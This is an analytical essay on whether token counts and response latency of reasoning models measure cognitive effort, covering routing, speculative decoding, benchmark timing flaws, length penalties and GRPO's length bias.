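In a mixture-of-experts model, part of each layer consists of separate blocks of weights called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. An example is Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, the model in *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026). The name means that it has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them for any one token. Its weights therefore require 34 billion operations per token, about a quarter as many as in the dense model, although it is nearly six times as large.

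Mixture-of-experts routing changes how much compute each token takes, but the amount usually stays fixed within a model. The router may pick different experts for a chemical formula and a line of poetry, but it normally picks the same number of them. Token counts therefore track arithmetic about as well in a mixture-of-experts model as in a dense one, until attention makes up a significant share of the compute. That happens earlier in the trace than in a dense model because applying the weights takes less compute.

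Easy tokens would take less compute in an early-exit model. Such a model can stop partway through its layers, for example when it is already confident about the next token, as in one version of the *Depth-Adaptive Transformer* (2019). The reduction in compute is smaller than the number of skipped layers suggests, because the model still has to compute those layers' cache entries for later tokens to attend to. Two 600-token traces from such a model could still differ considerably in compute, with the one containing more easy tokens using less.

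A looped, or recurrent-depth, model runs the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more work without writing more text. The number of loops can vary with the input if the model has a rule for when to stop. Otherwise somebody has to choose the number. *BDH-CQ* (2026) presents a model that reasons in its internal states and lets the user choose how much. On the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, the model solved 111 within two attempts at the minimum setting, which cost $0.00088 per task, and 118 at the standard setting, which cost $0.00265. Counting only the tokens the model wrote would miss most of this threefold difference in cost. But the difference does not show that the model allocated more computing to harder tasks, because the user chose the setting.

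Mixture-of-experts is common among reasoning models from 2025 and 2026 with published designs, while early exit and looping are still mostly confined to research. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS and Qwen3 all run each layer once per token. OpenAI, Google and xAI have not published enough detail about o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 to rule out designs in which computation per token varies more. A service may also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check. This affects the number of passes and the response time more than the text.

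### What a reported count leaves out

Models split text into tokens differently. *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, Nous Research's comparison of models available in mid-2025, found between 3 and 3.4 characters per token in open models, so a trace of the same length can take about 13% more tokens in one model than in another. Wording affects token counts much more. On a competition problem about apple trees, one version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3,104 reasoning tokens and GPT-OSS-120B only 268, partly because GPT-OSS leaves out unnecessary words and checks its results less often.

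The amount of text a token covers can also vary by language within one model. Developers build a tokenizer from a large body of text, and it tends to break languages that are rare in that text into smaller pieces. Suppose the same argument takes 200 tokens in English and 500 in Burmese. The model does two and a half times as much arithmetic in Burmese, and the token count reflects that, but the argument is no harder. Researchers who translate their test items would have to compare problems within each language.

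Many companies that sell commercial models hide the original trace, partly to stop competitors from training on it, and show users a shortened version. Nous Research detected this by dividing the number of characters users received by the number of tokens the company charged for. Open models had the usual ratio of 3 or more characters per token. Gemini models had a ratio of about 1, which suggests that Google condensed the trace to roughly a third of its length. For OpenAI's models and the newer Claude models, the ratio was about 0.3, and the visible text did not get longer as the number of billed tokens rose, so the number of visible words had almost no relation to how much those models wrote.

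Nous Research found that the reasoning-token counts reported by services were also unreliable. Claude's count covered only the shortened version of the reasoning, and some other services reported more reasoning tokens than tokens in the whole output. Nous Research mostly used the billed total instead, which includes the final answer. That is reasonable for long traces, but for a problem such as 47 + 38, the answer and its explanation could be a large part of that total. These findings apply to mid-2025 services, and companies can change their reporting without changing the model.

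Even an accurate token count can be useless for some purposes. Wani and colleagues, who took most of their figures from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, found that a version of Grok 4.20 without reasoning produced 870,000 output tokens on an instruction-following test, while the version with reasoning produced 48,000. They excluded the pair from their averages because the model had probably failed, perhaps by repeating itself without stopping. All 870,000 tokens still had to be computed, so the count is valid as a measure of computing used, but it doesn't measure how demanding the questions were.

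Parallel sampling creates a different difficulty. A system can write many traces for the same problem and choose the most common answer. If it reports only one trace, the token count is too low by a factor equal to the number of traces. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) calculates total compute as the compute for one trace multiplied by the number of traces. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, sampled 48 answers to each problem from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with GPT-OSS-120B at its medium setting. One answer took about 6,400 tokens and all 48 took about 307,600.

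Many short traces aren't equivalent to one long trace with the same number of tokens either. The dense 70-billion-parameter model would need about 4.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations to write 48 separate traces of 6,400 tokens. A single trace of the same total length would need about 16.7 × 10<sup>16</sup>, or 3.7 times as many, because the model would have to attend to much more preceding text for the later tokens. There is no clear human equivalent either. Forty-eight samples are more like 48 people answering separately than one person thinking 48 times as long, and adding up the 48 people's response times wouldn't measure how hard any one of them had thought.

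### How much of the fixed computation does a token use?

Every token goes through the same layers, so a measure of intensity would have to come from what the layers do. Chen and colleagues propose one such measure, the deep-thinking ratio. A model normally converts its internal numbers into probabilities for the next token only after the last layer. Chen and colleagues apply the same conversion after every layer, to see what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there, and find the layer at which the prediction first comes close to the final one. The prediction often settles early for words such as "and", but it may keep changing until the last few layers for the number after an equals sign.

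They measure closeness with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If *p* holds the final probabilities and *q* those at an earlier layer,

*D* = *H*((*p* + *q*)/2) − ½*H*(*p*) − ½*H*(*q*),

where *H* is entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the possible tokens. A token settles at the first layer where *D* is 0.5 or less. It is a deep-thinking token if that layer is at least 85% of the way through the model, which in GPT-OSS-120B, with 36 layers, means layer 31 or later. Then

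deep-thinking ratio = deep-thinking tokens / all tokens generated.

Chen and colleagues tested eight model configurations, including GPT-OSS at three effort settings, on three mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered each question 25 times. For each combination of model and test, they sorted the answers into five groups by deep-thinking ratio and correlated the ratio with accuracy across the groups. The average correlation was 0.687. When they sorted by token count instead, it was −0.594, so longer traces were usually less accurate.

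These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each one rests on five points, so it has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, and 12 of the 32 do. The groups also mix different questions, so part of the pattern may arise because hard questions produce long traces with low ratios and wrong answers. The result also depends on how closeness is measured. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, the correlation was 0.869 with the Jensen–Shannon divergence and −0.698 with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Chen and colleagues attribute the reversal to instability in the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is plausible. They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence because it is symmetric and bounded, and they also cite its stronger correlations with accuracy.

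The deep-thinking ratio is an awkward measure of effort because it falls when the user raises GPT-OSS-120B's effort setting, even though accuracy improves. Chen and colleagues suggest that at higher settings the model spreads its work over more tokens, each of which needs less revision. They warn that the ratio may not be comparable between models or settings. In one of their examples, a wrong answer to a geometry problem took 27,724 tokens with a ratio of 13.9%, and a correct one took 3,725 tokens with a ratio of 19.0%. The wrong answer therefore contained about 3,850 deep-thinking tokens, and the correct one about 710. The model exerted itself more on the correct answer if effort is an average intensity, but over five times as much on the wrong answer if effort is a total.

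The ratio doesn't measure extra computing either, because a token whose prediction settles at layer 5 still goes through the other 31 layers. Those layers may still be doing useful work, since they also produce results that later tokens use through attention, and the next-token prediction wouldn't reveal that work.

Chen and colleagues found that the ratio is useful for choosing among answers. A majority vote among the half of the 48 samples with the highest ratios did as well as or better than a vote among all 48, and used about half the tokens. On AIME 2025, the first 50 tokens of each trace were enough to choose which samples to keep. This counts a little against the effort interpretation, because in the examples they print, the model is still restating the problem at that point and has not reached the hard steps.

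To count as a measure of effort, the deep-thinking ratio would have to rise on harder steps when the question and effort setting are held fixed. To track anything like the decision that psychologists describe in people, it should also rise when a better answer is worth more and fall when intense processing is penalized more. Researchers would also have to show that late settling burdens the model in some way, and correlations with accuracy are not evidence of such a burden.

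Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, look at how the internal numbers change from one token to the next. At a given layer, these numbers (the hidden state) mark a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and as the model writes, the point traces a path. The directness of the path is

directness = distance from start to end / length of the path travelled.

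Directness is 1 for a straight line and close to 0 for a path that wanders back to where it began. Longer paths tend to be less direct simply because of their length. A random walk of 100 steps ends about 10 steps from its start, for a directness of about 0.1, while one of 400 steps ends about 20 steps away, for a directness of about 0.05. Models write more on harder problems, so their paths would look less direct on those problems even if nothing else about the processing changed.

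Gjølbye and colleagues therefore corrected directness for the logarithm of the trace's length, much as Arthur had corrected for question length. They used 1,500 problems in programming, mathematics and logic, and estimated each problem's difficulty from how often 32 models solved it, not from the length of the traces. They compared six reasoning models with similar models without reasoning training.

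On programming problems, the typical correlation between difficulty and directness in the reasoning models was −0.73 before correcting for length and +0.41 after, meaning that harder problems went with more direct paths after the correction. In the comparison models, the corrected correlation was −0.04. The difference between the two kinds of model was much smaller in mathematics (+0.05 against −0.11) and nearly absent in logic (+0.26 against +0.24), so the claim in the title holds best for programming.

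This result matters for token counts even if directness has nothing to do with effort, because some aspect of the processing on hard programming problems varies with difficulty in a way that trace length does not capture. However, the size of the effect depends on how one corrects for length, and some of the other corrections that Gjølbye and colleagues tried gave less stable results for directness.

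It is also unclear why a straighter path should mean more effort. It could just as well mean that the model found an efficient route, and a person who sees at once how to solve a problem usually exerts less effort. To use directness as a measure of effort, researchers would need a reason to expect it to increase with effort, evidence that it responds to incentives as well as to difficulty, and an explanation of what produces it. Gjølbye and colleagues tried to change the paths by altering the hidden states along the direction that encodes difficulty, but the paths did not change in proportion.

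## Do the seconds a model takes say anything about its processing?

Latency is a poor substitute for human response time, although both are measured in seconds. On a commercial service, the same model can take seven seconds or seven minutes to answer the same question, depending on when someone asks. On a machine the researcher controls, latency mostly gives the same information as the token count.

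### The parts of latency

A question to a hosted model travels over the internet to a data centre and may wait there for a free machine. The model then reads the question and writes its answer token by token. *Cheaply Evaluating Inference Efficiency Metrics for Autoregressive Transformer APIs* (2023) expresses this as

latency = time to read the prompt + (output tokens − 1) × time per token + overhead.

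The prompt is everything the model receives, including any instructions. Processing it also produces the first output token, which is why there is a "− 1". Overhead covers network delay, time spent in the queue and slowdowns caused by other users' requests. A reasoning model's output tokens include its reasoning trace, even if the company hides it.

*Time Will Tell* (2024) points out that writing the output usually takes up most of a model's response time. Latency therefore follows the token count as long as nothing else changes. Suppose a model writes 500 tokens for an easy problem and 700 for a harder one that needs more reasoning. At 20 milliseconds per token, the responses take 10 and 14 seconds. When the service is busy and each token takes 35 milliseconds, the easy problem takes 17.5 seconds. A researcher who timed the easy problem at a busy moment and the hard one at a quiet moment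 would put them in the wrong order.

### What changes besides the problem

Companies process many users' requests together in batches because this uses the chips more efficiently. Requests arrive at different times, however, so with simple batching either early requests wait for later ones or new requests wait until the current batch finishes (*UELLM*, 2024). *A Queueing Theoretic Perspective on Low-Latency LLM Inference with Variable Token Length* (Yang, Jiao and Xu, 2024) models the time for a batch as depending on its size and its longest answer, so a 60-token answer to 47 + 38 could be delayed by another user's 5,000-token essay. The paper also analyses a form of batching that avoids this wait, but a request can still slow down when it shares the chips with many others. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that larger batches raise both a system's total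 output and its latency, until the output stops growing and the delays get rapidly worse.

Prompt caching can shorten reading time by letting a service reuse stored intermediate results when a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* reports that reading time grows almost linearly with the number of uncached tokens. If an experiment puts the same 1,500 tokens of instructions before every 100-token question, the model has to read 1,600 tokens for the first question and perhaps only 100 for each later one, so the first question looks slow whatever its difficulty.

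The time per token depends on the chip and on numerical precision, the number of bits used to store each weight. A provider may send one request to a newer chip and the next to an older one. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) lists mixed hardware, throttling, queues and caches among the hidden sources of variation in hosted models, and notes that these differ between providers and change over time. It also notes that processing requests together can change what a model writes. A busy service may therefore affect token counts too, though nothing suggests that it affects them nearly as much as response time.

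Bian, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured the size of these effects on real services in the summer of 2025. For *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?*, they sent identical questions to hosted models every hour for five days, with answers of up to 512 tokens. Llama-3.1-405B, an open model accessed through Together AI, took between 6.5 and 449.9 seconds, a 69-fold range. The standard deviation of latency was 4% of the average for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 37% for GPT-4o and 135% for Llama-3.1-70B, though the last figure was only 43% when the requests came from South Carolina instead of Wisconsin. On one of the days, Llama-3.1-405B answered faster than Llama-3.1-70B. In a later test, paying for OpenAI's priority service cut GPT-4o's average latency from 9.39 to 5.08 seconds, and there is no reason to think that the model did less work.

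Repeating each request helps, but the number of repeats needed depends on the service. If the 10-second request in the example varied as much as GPT-4o's latencies did, a researcher would need about 14 requests per problem for an 80% chance of detecting the 4-second difference. With the variation of Llama-3.1-70B, it would take about 180. Both figures assume that the delays are independent and roughly bell-shaped, and they are probably too low, since requests sent during the same slow hour are all delayed.

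Averaging repeated timings removes only the delays unrelated to the problem. If one kind of text regularly arrives faster than another, averaging makes that difference clearer.

### Speculative decoding

A technique called speculative decoding produces this sort of difference. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single forward pass, which takes little longer than a pass for one token. The large model accepts the drafted tokens from left to right until it rejects one. It replaces that token with its own and discards the rest of the draft. If it accepts the whole draft, it adds one more token of its own. The small model then starts drafting again from there.

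For example, after "The capital of France is" the small model might draft "Paris", a comma, "and" and "it". The large model accepts "Paris" and the comma, and replaces "and" with "which", so one pass of the large model produces three tokens. The usual acceptance rule keeps the text statistically the same as if the large model had written it alone, so the technique changes the latency but not the average token count.

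The gain depends on how often the large model accepts a drafted token, which *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) estimates by dividing the number of accepted tokens by the number drafted. It also depends on *c*, the small model's time per token divided by the large model's. If the small model drafts *k* tokens at a time and the large model accepts each with the same probability *α*, the standard formulas are

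tokens per pass = (1 − *α*<sup>*k*+1</sup>) / (1 − *α*)

speed-up = tokens per pass / (1 + *kc*).

The table applies them to the 500 tokens that took 10 seconds, with drafts of four tokens and a small model that runs twenty times as fast as the large one (*c* = 0.05).

| Chance that the large model accepts a drafted token | Tokens per pass | Time for 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 8.4 s |
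| 50% | 1.9 | 6.2 s |
| 70% | 2.8 | 4.3 s |
| 90% | 4.1 | 2.9 s |

Two traces of equal length can therefore differ almost threefold in latency because the small model predicts one more accurately than the other. The less predictable trace also takes more computation, since the large model processes drafted tokens that it then rejects.

People read predictable words faster, and psychologists treat this as evidence about how readers process language. A researcher who timed a model on predictable and unpredictable text could find the same pattern. But the pattern would disappear if the company running the model switched off speculative decoding, even though the model would still write the same text.

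Several studies have measured how much timing depends on content. Abdellatif (2026), in *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding*, collected 99,768 drafted tokens from 200 prompts and found that task type predicted acceptance better than a token's position in the draft did. Within each type, acceptance fell as entropy rose, but only weakly, with correlations between −0.15 and −0.20. Across types this relation did not hold, because chat had both the highest entropy and the highest acceptance rate. Abdellatif attributes this to the stock phrases that chat models learn in training. The resemblance to human reading is thus probably loose, and comparing chat with other tasks could give the opposite of the result expected from entropy.

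The speed-up from speculative decoding also varies by language. *The Disparate Impacts of Speculative Decoding* (2025) tested a pair of small Qwen models on school mathematics problems in several languages. The average acceptance rate differed by 13% between the fastest and slowest languages, and Japanese had both the lowest accuracy and the smallest speed-up. At least part of this slowness would come from the small model's poor guesses, but someone who knew only the latencies and errors would see a model that, much like a person, slows down where it does badly.

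These effects also appear in commercial services. In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) inferred what users and language models were discussing from only the timing of their encrypted traffic. On open-source systems, they identified the topic of a conversation with over 90% precision. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could tell certain messages apart or infer the user's language. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) uses a related signal, the number of tokens that arrive at each step. Both studies are about privacy, but they also show that a difference in latency between two questions can come from how the response is delivered.

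### What did the clocks in two medical studies measure?

Medical researchers have begun to report latency alongside accuracy. Nguyen, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models*, gave six models 1,766 multiple-choice questions on oral and facial surgery. The median time was 0.2 seconds for GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, 2.1 seconds for o3 and 3.1 seconds for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers told the models not to explain their answers, so that time would reflect "internal reasoning speed" and not wordiness. That works for GPT-4o, but o3 still writes a hidden reasoning trace before it answers, which probably accounts for most of the tenfold gap between the two.

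Nguyen and colleagues put ten questions in each request and timed the request. *Batch Prompting* (2023) recommends grouping questions this way to save money and time, and doing so also spreads the overhead over ten questions. A median of 0.2 seconds is too short for a model to read ten questions and write a table of ten answers, so the published times are presumably request times divided by ten. A surgeon who asked GPT-4o a single question would wait longer than 0.2 seconds, because the overhead would not be divided among ten questions.

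Three of the reasoning configurations were faster on questions they got right than on those they got wrong. For o3, the median times were 2.0 seconds for right answers and 2.5 for wrong ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that when a model's early reasoning fails, it extends its chain of thought to look for another approach. But each request contained ten questions and had only one recorded time, so their data can show only that requests with more wrong answers took longer.

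The published statistics fit this reading. Nguyen and colleagues compared the six models with a test whose statistic is always smaller than the number of observations, and they report a value of 8,092. Six models with 177 requests each give only 1,062 timings, so the analysis must have counted every question as a separate measurement, which overstates the statistical significance of the results. The slowest right answer and the slowest wrong answer also took the same time, 15.5 seconds for o3 and 12.6 seconds for Gemini 2.5 Pro, as one would expect if the slowest request contained answers of both kinds.

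The difference may still be real. Requests with harder questions would produce both longer traces and more errors. Wang also found that models write more when they fail, even on the same problem. To separate these explanations, Nguyen and colleagues would have needed to send one question at a time, repeat each one and record the token counts.

The numbers in the other study are harder to interpret. In *Prompt-dependent performance of multimodal AI model in oral diagnosis*, Hassanein, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a photograph and a short case history for each of 300 mouth lesions and asked for the three most likely diagnoses. For the simplest prompt, they report an average latency of 34.7 milliseconds for about 72 tokens. That is more than 2,000 tokens a second, about forty times the speed in the worked example, and it leaves no time for network delays or for processing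 the photograph.

The article is inconsistent about the unit of latency. The text uses milliseconds, but a table gives the effect of latency "per s", and its footnote puts the standard deviation at about 9 seconds. If the average was really 34.7 seconds, the model produced about two visible tokens a second. This would be very slow for the visible text alone, but plausible for a reasoning model that first writes a long hidden trace. The instruction to answer without intermediate reasoning would not necessarily stop the model from writing one. If it did write one, the latency included the time spent on the trace, but the count of 72 tokens left the trace out.

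If the latency figures really are in milliseconds, they probably measure something other than the time the model took to answer, such as the time taken to send the request. Hassanein and colleagues found that latency did not predict whether the model's first diagnosis was correct. Until someone confirms the unit, that result is not evidence for or against any claim about how the model reasons.

### Timing a model on a controlled machine

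De Varda counted tokens rather than seconds because hardware affects timing, MIT News reported. But a chip that is slower by the same factor on every problem would leave the correlation with human times almost unchanged. The comparison becomes unreliable when conditions change between one problem and the next, and conditions on hosted services change all the time. *Batch Prompting* gives a similar reason for preferring tokens to seconds, which is that measurements in tokens stay valid longer as services change.

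Response times become usable when a researcher runs a model with downloadable weights on a machine that does nothing else. The model should handle one request at a time, with the same software and numerical precision throughout, and with speculative decoding and caching between questions turned off. The researcher should also repeat every problem in shuffled order, so that a warm chip or a temporary slowdown doesn't always affect the same problem.

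Few published experiments meet all these conditions. For *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry*, Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues (2026) ran 32 open-weight models on their own workstations and logged the hardware, settings, timing and token counts, as such an experiment should. But they processed requests in batches, which made generation two to five times as fast, so the time for a batch can't be assigned to any single problem. Their software also stores weights in 4 bits by default, partly for speed. The same model in 16 bits would take a different amount of time and might produce different text.

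Hu and Wang came closer in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*. They used two open-weight models, changed only the effort setting, and used greedy decoding, which should make a model write the same trace every time. If they had timed repeated runs on an otherwise idle machine, they could have measured timing noise directly as the variation between runs. They counted tokens, which they call "a coarse proxy", because that is the standard measure and allows a comparison with de Varda's results.

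On a controlled machine, a researcher can use Donders's subtraction. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* isolates the time spent processing the prompt by making the model produce exactly one token. Subtracting that time from the full latency leaves the time spent generating the rest of the output. Donders could not be sure that adding a stage left the others unchanged, but a standard model finishes processing the prompt before it starts generating, and the times of the two steps add up to the total.

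For a standard model, the remaining time is then roughly proportional to the token count, although computation per token grows slowly as the text gets longer. It supports the same conclusions as the token count, with more noise. It is also a poor measure of computation. A model reads the tokens of a prompt together but writes its answer one token at a time, so it might take half a second to read a 2,000-token ARC puzzle and 10 seconds to write a 500-token trace, although the reading takes more arithmetic. Likewise, if a system writes 48 answers in parallel on enough chips, the whole set takes about as long as the longest answer.

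Latency can provide information that token counts miss when the work per token varies, as in early-exit models and in looped models that control how many times their layers run. To test for this, a researcher could fit a linear regression that predicts latency from prompt and output length, then check whether the model takes longer than predicted on harder problems. In a looped model, the extra time would be evidence of extra computation. In a standard model, it should be close to zero, and if it isn't, the researcher should first check whether the software is causing the delay.

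## What makes a reasoning trace long: the problem, or the way the model was trained?

A model usually writes more on harder problems, but its training sets how much more, and can determine which of two problems gets the longer trace. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained copies of the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with different length penalties. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, the copy trained without a penalty averaged more than 12,000 tokens per problem and got 19.5% right. The most accurate penalised copy averaged about 6,600 tokens and got 24.7% right. The problems and the starting model were the same, so the difference in length came from training.

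### How a reward for right answers changes length

In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model attempts each problem several times, and training then makes the text of the correct attempts more probable and the text of the incorrect ones less probable.

Such a reward changes the length of traces even though it doesn't directly score length. A trace ends when the model produces a closing token, and training changes the probability of that token like any other. If attempts that check the arithmetic a second time are right more often, training makes the closing token less likely at the point where the check would begin, and traces get longer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, wrote steadily longer responses throughout its training.

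Rewarding only right answers doesn't discourage long traces that reach them, so developers add limits. One is a cap on tokens during training, which was 16,000 in Nohara and colleagues' runs. An attempt that reaches the cap normally has no final answer and gets no reward, so training discourages traces that come close to it. Another limit is a penalty that lowers the reward with each token.

Some rewards change response length largely regardless of the problem. Developers also train chat models on predictions of which answer people would prefer, and people often prefer the longer one, so this training can lengthen answers to easy and hard questions alike. Training can also shorten responses. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) trained small reasoning models to prefer the shorter of their own responses, without checking which were right. On the same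 mathematics problems, correct responses became 10% to 25% shorter, wrong ones shrank more, and accuracy stayed fairly stable.

### The price of a token

A small calculation shows how much a length penalty can matter. Suppose that a model that writes *n* tokens on a problem gets it right with probability

chance of success = 1 − e<sup>−*n*/*k*</sup>,

where *k* is the problem's difficulty. After *k* tokens the chance of success is about 63%, so a problem with *k* = 800 needs four times as much text as one with *k* = 200 to reach the same chance. If a right answer earns 1 and every token costs *c*, the expected reward is

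1 − e<sup>−*n*/*k*</sup> − *cn*.

One more token raises the chance of success by about e<sup>−*n*/*k*</sup>/*k* and costs *c*. It pays to go on until these are equal, which happens at

best length = *k* ln(1/(*ck*)).

At that length the chance of success is 1 − *ck*. If *ck* is 1 or more, even the first token reduces the net reward, so the best length is zero.

| Price of a token | Easier problem (*k* = 200) | Harder problem (*k* = 800) |
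|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 782 tokens, 98% right | 2,021 tokens, 92% right |
| 0.001 | 322 tokens, 80% right | 179 tokens, 20% right |
| 0.001 × the model's accuracy on the problem | 358 tokens, 83% right | 649 tokens, 56% right |

The harder problem gets a longer trace than the easier one when the length penalty is low, but a shorter trace when the penalty is ten times higher, because the extra text it needs would then reduce the reward more than the added chance of success would raise it. The difficulty of the problems and the success that a given amount of text brings are the same in both rows. If people take longer on the harder problem, the first model's token counts would agree with human response times and the second model's would disagree, even though the models differ only in the size of the penalty.

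The third row resembles ALP, one of the penalties that Nohara and colleagues used. ALP multiplies the penalty per token by the model's current accuracy on the problem, so it penalizes tokens more on easy problems than on hard ones. This row is calculated on the assumption that training settles where the penalty and accuracy are consistent. The harder problem gets the longer trace again, this time because the developers designed the reward to favor longer traces on harder problems.

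In this calculation the best length rises with difficulty until *k* = 1/(*ce*), where *e* is about 2.718, then falls. With a per-token penalty of *c* = 0.0001, the turning point is a difficulty of about 3,700, where the model writes about 3,700 tokens and gets 63% right. A token cap has a milder effect. If the program stops every trace at 1,000 tokens, the two problems in the first row get 782 and 1,000 tokens, which removes most of the difference between them.

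No real model follows the formula exactly. For example, it assumes that more text always helps, but Nohara and colleagues found that accuracy often peaked at a middle length and then levelled off or fell. For the versions that wrote the most, the most common answer was right on more problems, but single attempts differed from that answer more often.

### A length bias in a common training algorithm

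Length can also change because of a detail in the training algorithm that nobody intended as a statement about length. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found one in GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero. GRPO samples a group of attempts at a problem and scores each against the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

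A positive advantage makes the tokens of that attempt more probable, and a negative one less probable. But GRPO divides the adjustment for each token by the number of tokens in the attempt. Suppose the model gets two of four attempts at a problem right. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the advantage is +1 for each correct attempt and −1 for each wrong one.

| Attempt | Advantage | Adjustment per token |
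|---|---|---|
| Right, 200 tokens | +1 | +0.005 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +1 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, 200 tokens | −1 | −0.005 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.001 |

Each token in the short right attempt gets five times as much encouragement as each token in the long one, and each token in the short wrong attempt gets five times as much discouragement as each token in the long one. Over many rounds, right attempts become shorter and wrong attempts longer. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise concludes that GRPO favours shorter responses if the model learns only from right attempts, and longer ones if it learns only from wrong attempts.

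Dividing by the standard deviation also raises the relative weight of problems that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. It multiplies the adjustments by 2 if half of the attempts are right, but by about 3 if only one in eight is.

Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and compared the corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO, with the original on a small Qwen model. Responses grew along with the reward under both algorithms, so the bias does not fully explain why reasoning models write at length. But only under GRPO did responses keep growing after the gains in reward had slowed, and wrong answers on the test problems were much longer than under Dr. GRPO.

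Liu and colleagues checked five popular open-source implementations of an older algorithm, PPO, and found the same problem in all of them, even though PPO's published formula doesn't divide by length. They suspect that programmers copied the averaging step from pretraining, where it is harmless because every block of text has the same length. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, still lists rising response length without rising accuracy as a sign of the bias.

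This weakens one test of the demand reading, which is whether token counts rise with the model's error rate. The averaging step could produce that pattern even if harder problems didn't need more reasoning. A model makes mostly wrong attempts at hard problems, so GRPO lengthens its traces on them, whether or not the extra text helps. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) describes this effect in training on a hard set of problems, where it lasts until the model gets most of its attempts right. It is unknown how much of DeepSeek-R1's agreement with human response times comes from this effect. One way to find out would be to train two copies of a model, one with GRPO and one with Dr. GRPO, and correlate each copy's token counts with the same human times.

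### Models that learn from another model's traces

Many small reasoning models learn by distillation, in which developers train them to reproduce a large model's traces token by token, with no reward for right answers. Hu, Peng and colleagues tested how this affects the match with people in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)* (2026). They used the six tasks that Hu and Wang later used, and 14 models: DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, six models distilled from R1, and the ordinary versions of those six.

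The average correlation between token counts and human response times was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.34 for the distilled models. The ordinary versions of the distilled models, prompted to think step by step, reached 0.53. Distillation made the match with people worse, although it raised average accuracy from 85.7% to 90.0%. The distilled models wrote about as much as R1 overall, but often wrote their longest traces on different problems, and within tasks their token counts correlated with R1's at only 0.32.

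Noise might explain part of the drop, since each model answered each problem only once. But noise could explain all of it only if the distilled models' token counts were about 40% as reliable as those of the ordinary versions.

Hu and colleagues propose a "Linear Inflation Law", which says that distilled models' responses are about 2.44 times as long as those of the ordinary versions, whatever the problem. This can't explain the lower correlation, because multiplying every token count by the same number would leave it at 0.53. For it to fall to 0.34, distillation must have changed the relative lengths of traces for different problems, which an average multiplier doesn't show.

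They also conclude that reinforcement learning produces the human-like pattern and imitation destroys it. Their results for imitation are fairly convincing, but the claim about reinforcement learning is weaker, since DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, reached 0.56, and the six ordinary versions were close behind. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers may strengthen a pattern that models already have without it. Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how well their token counts follow human times, so a correlation found in one model is weak evidence about another with a different training history.

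### Length planned before the first token

In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) predicted how many tokens a model would write from its activations on the question alone, before the reasoning trace began. Activations are the numbers that each layer computes as the model reads. The prediction came from a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of these numbers fitted to data.

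Subtracting a particular vector from the activations made traces shorter and performance worse, while adding it made traces longer and sometimes improved performance. The vector works by changing the probability of the token that ends the reasoning.

This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the internal state and the length changed with it. The state that Sheng and colleagues found therefore seems to meet Borsboom's condition. But the token count then measures an expected length, which the model computes from the question using weights fixed in training. That expected length could reflect a learned estimate of how much text such questions usually need, or a cruder habit, such as writing more for anything that looks like geometry.

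Part of what looks like a decision to put more effort into a problem has already happened when the trace starts. People also size up problems before they begin, so this alone doesn't separate models from people. To be evidence that the model allocates effort, the planned length would also have to respond to incentives.

### Too much on easy problems, too little on hard ones

If training determines how long a reasoning trace is, it can produce traces of the wrong length. Su and colleagues studied two models with 1.5 billion parameters, R1-Distill and DeepScaler, on school and competition mathematics. They sampled ten answers to each question and labelled the question easy for a model if all ten were right and hard if all ten were wrong.

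On easy questions, length followed difficulty quite well. In the competition set, DeepScaler averaged 1,691 tokens on questions that were easy for both models and 2,962 on questions that were easy only for R1-Distill. But both models wrote more than they needed to, since the shortest of the ten answers was right for over 60% of questions.

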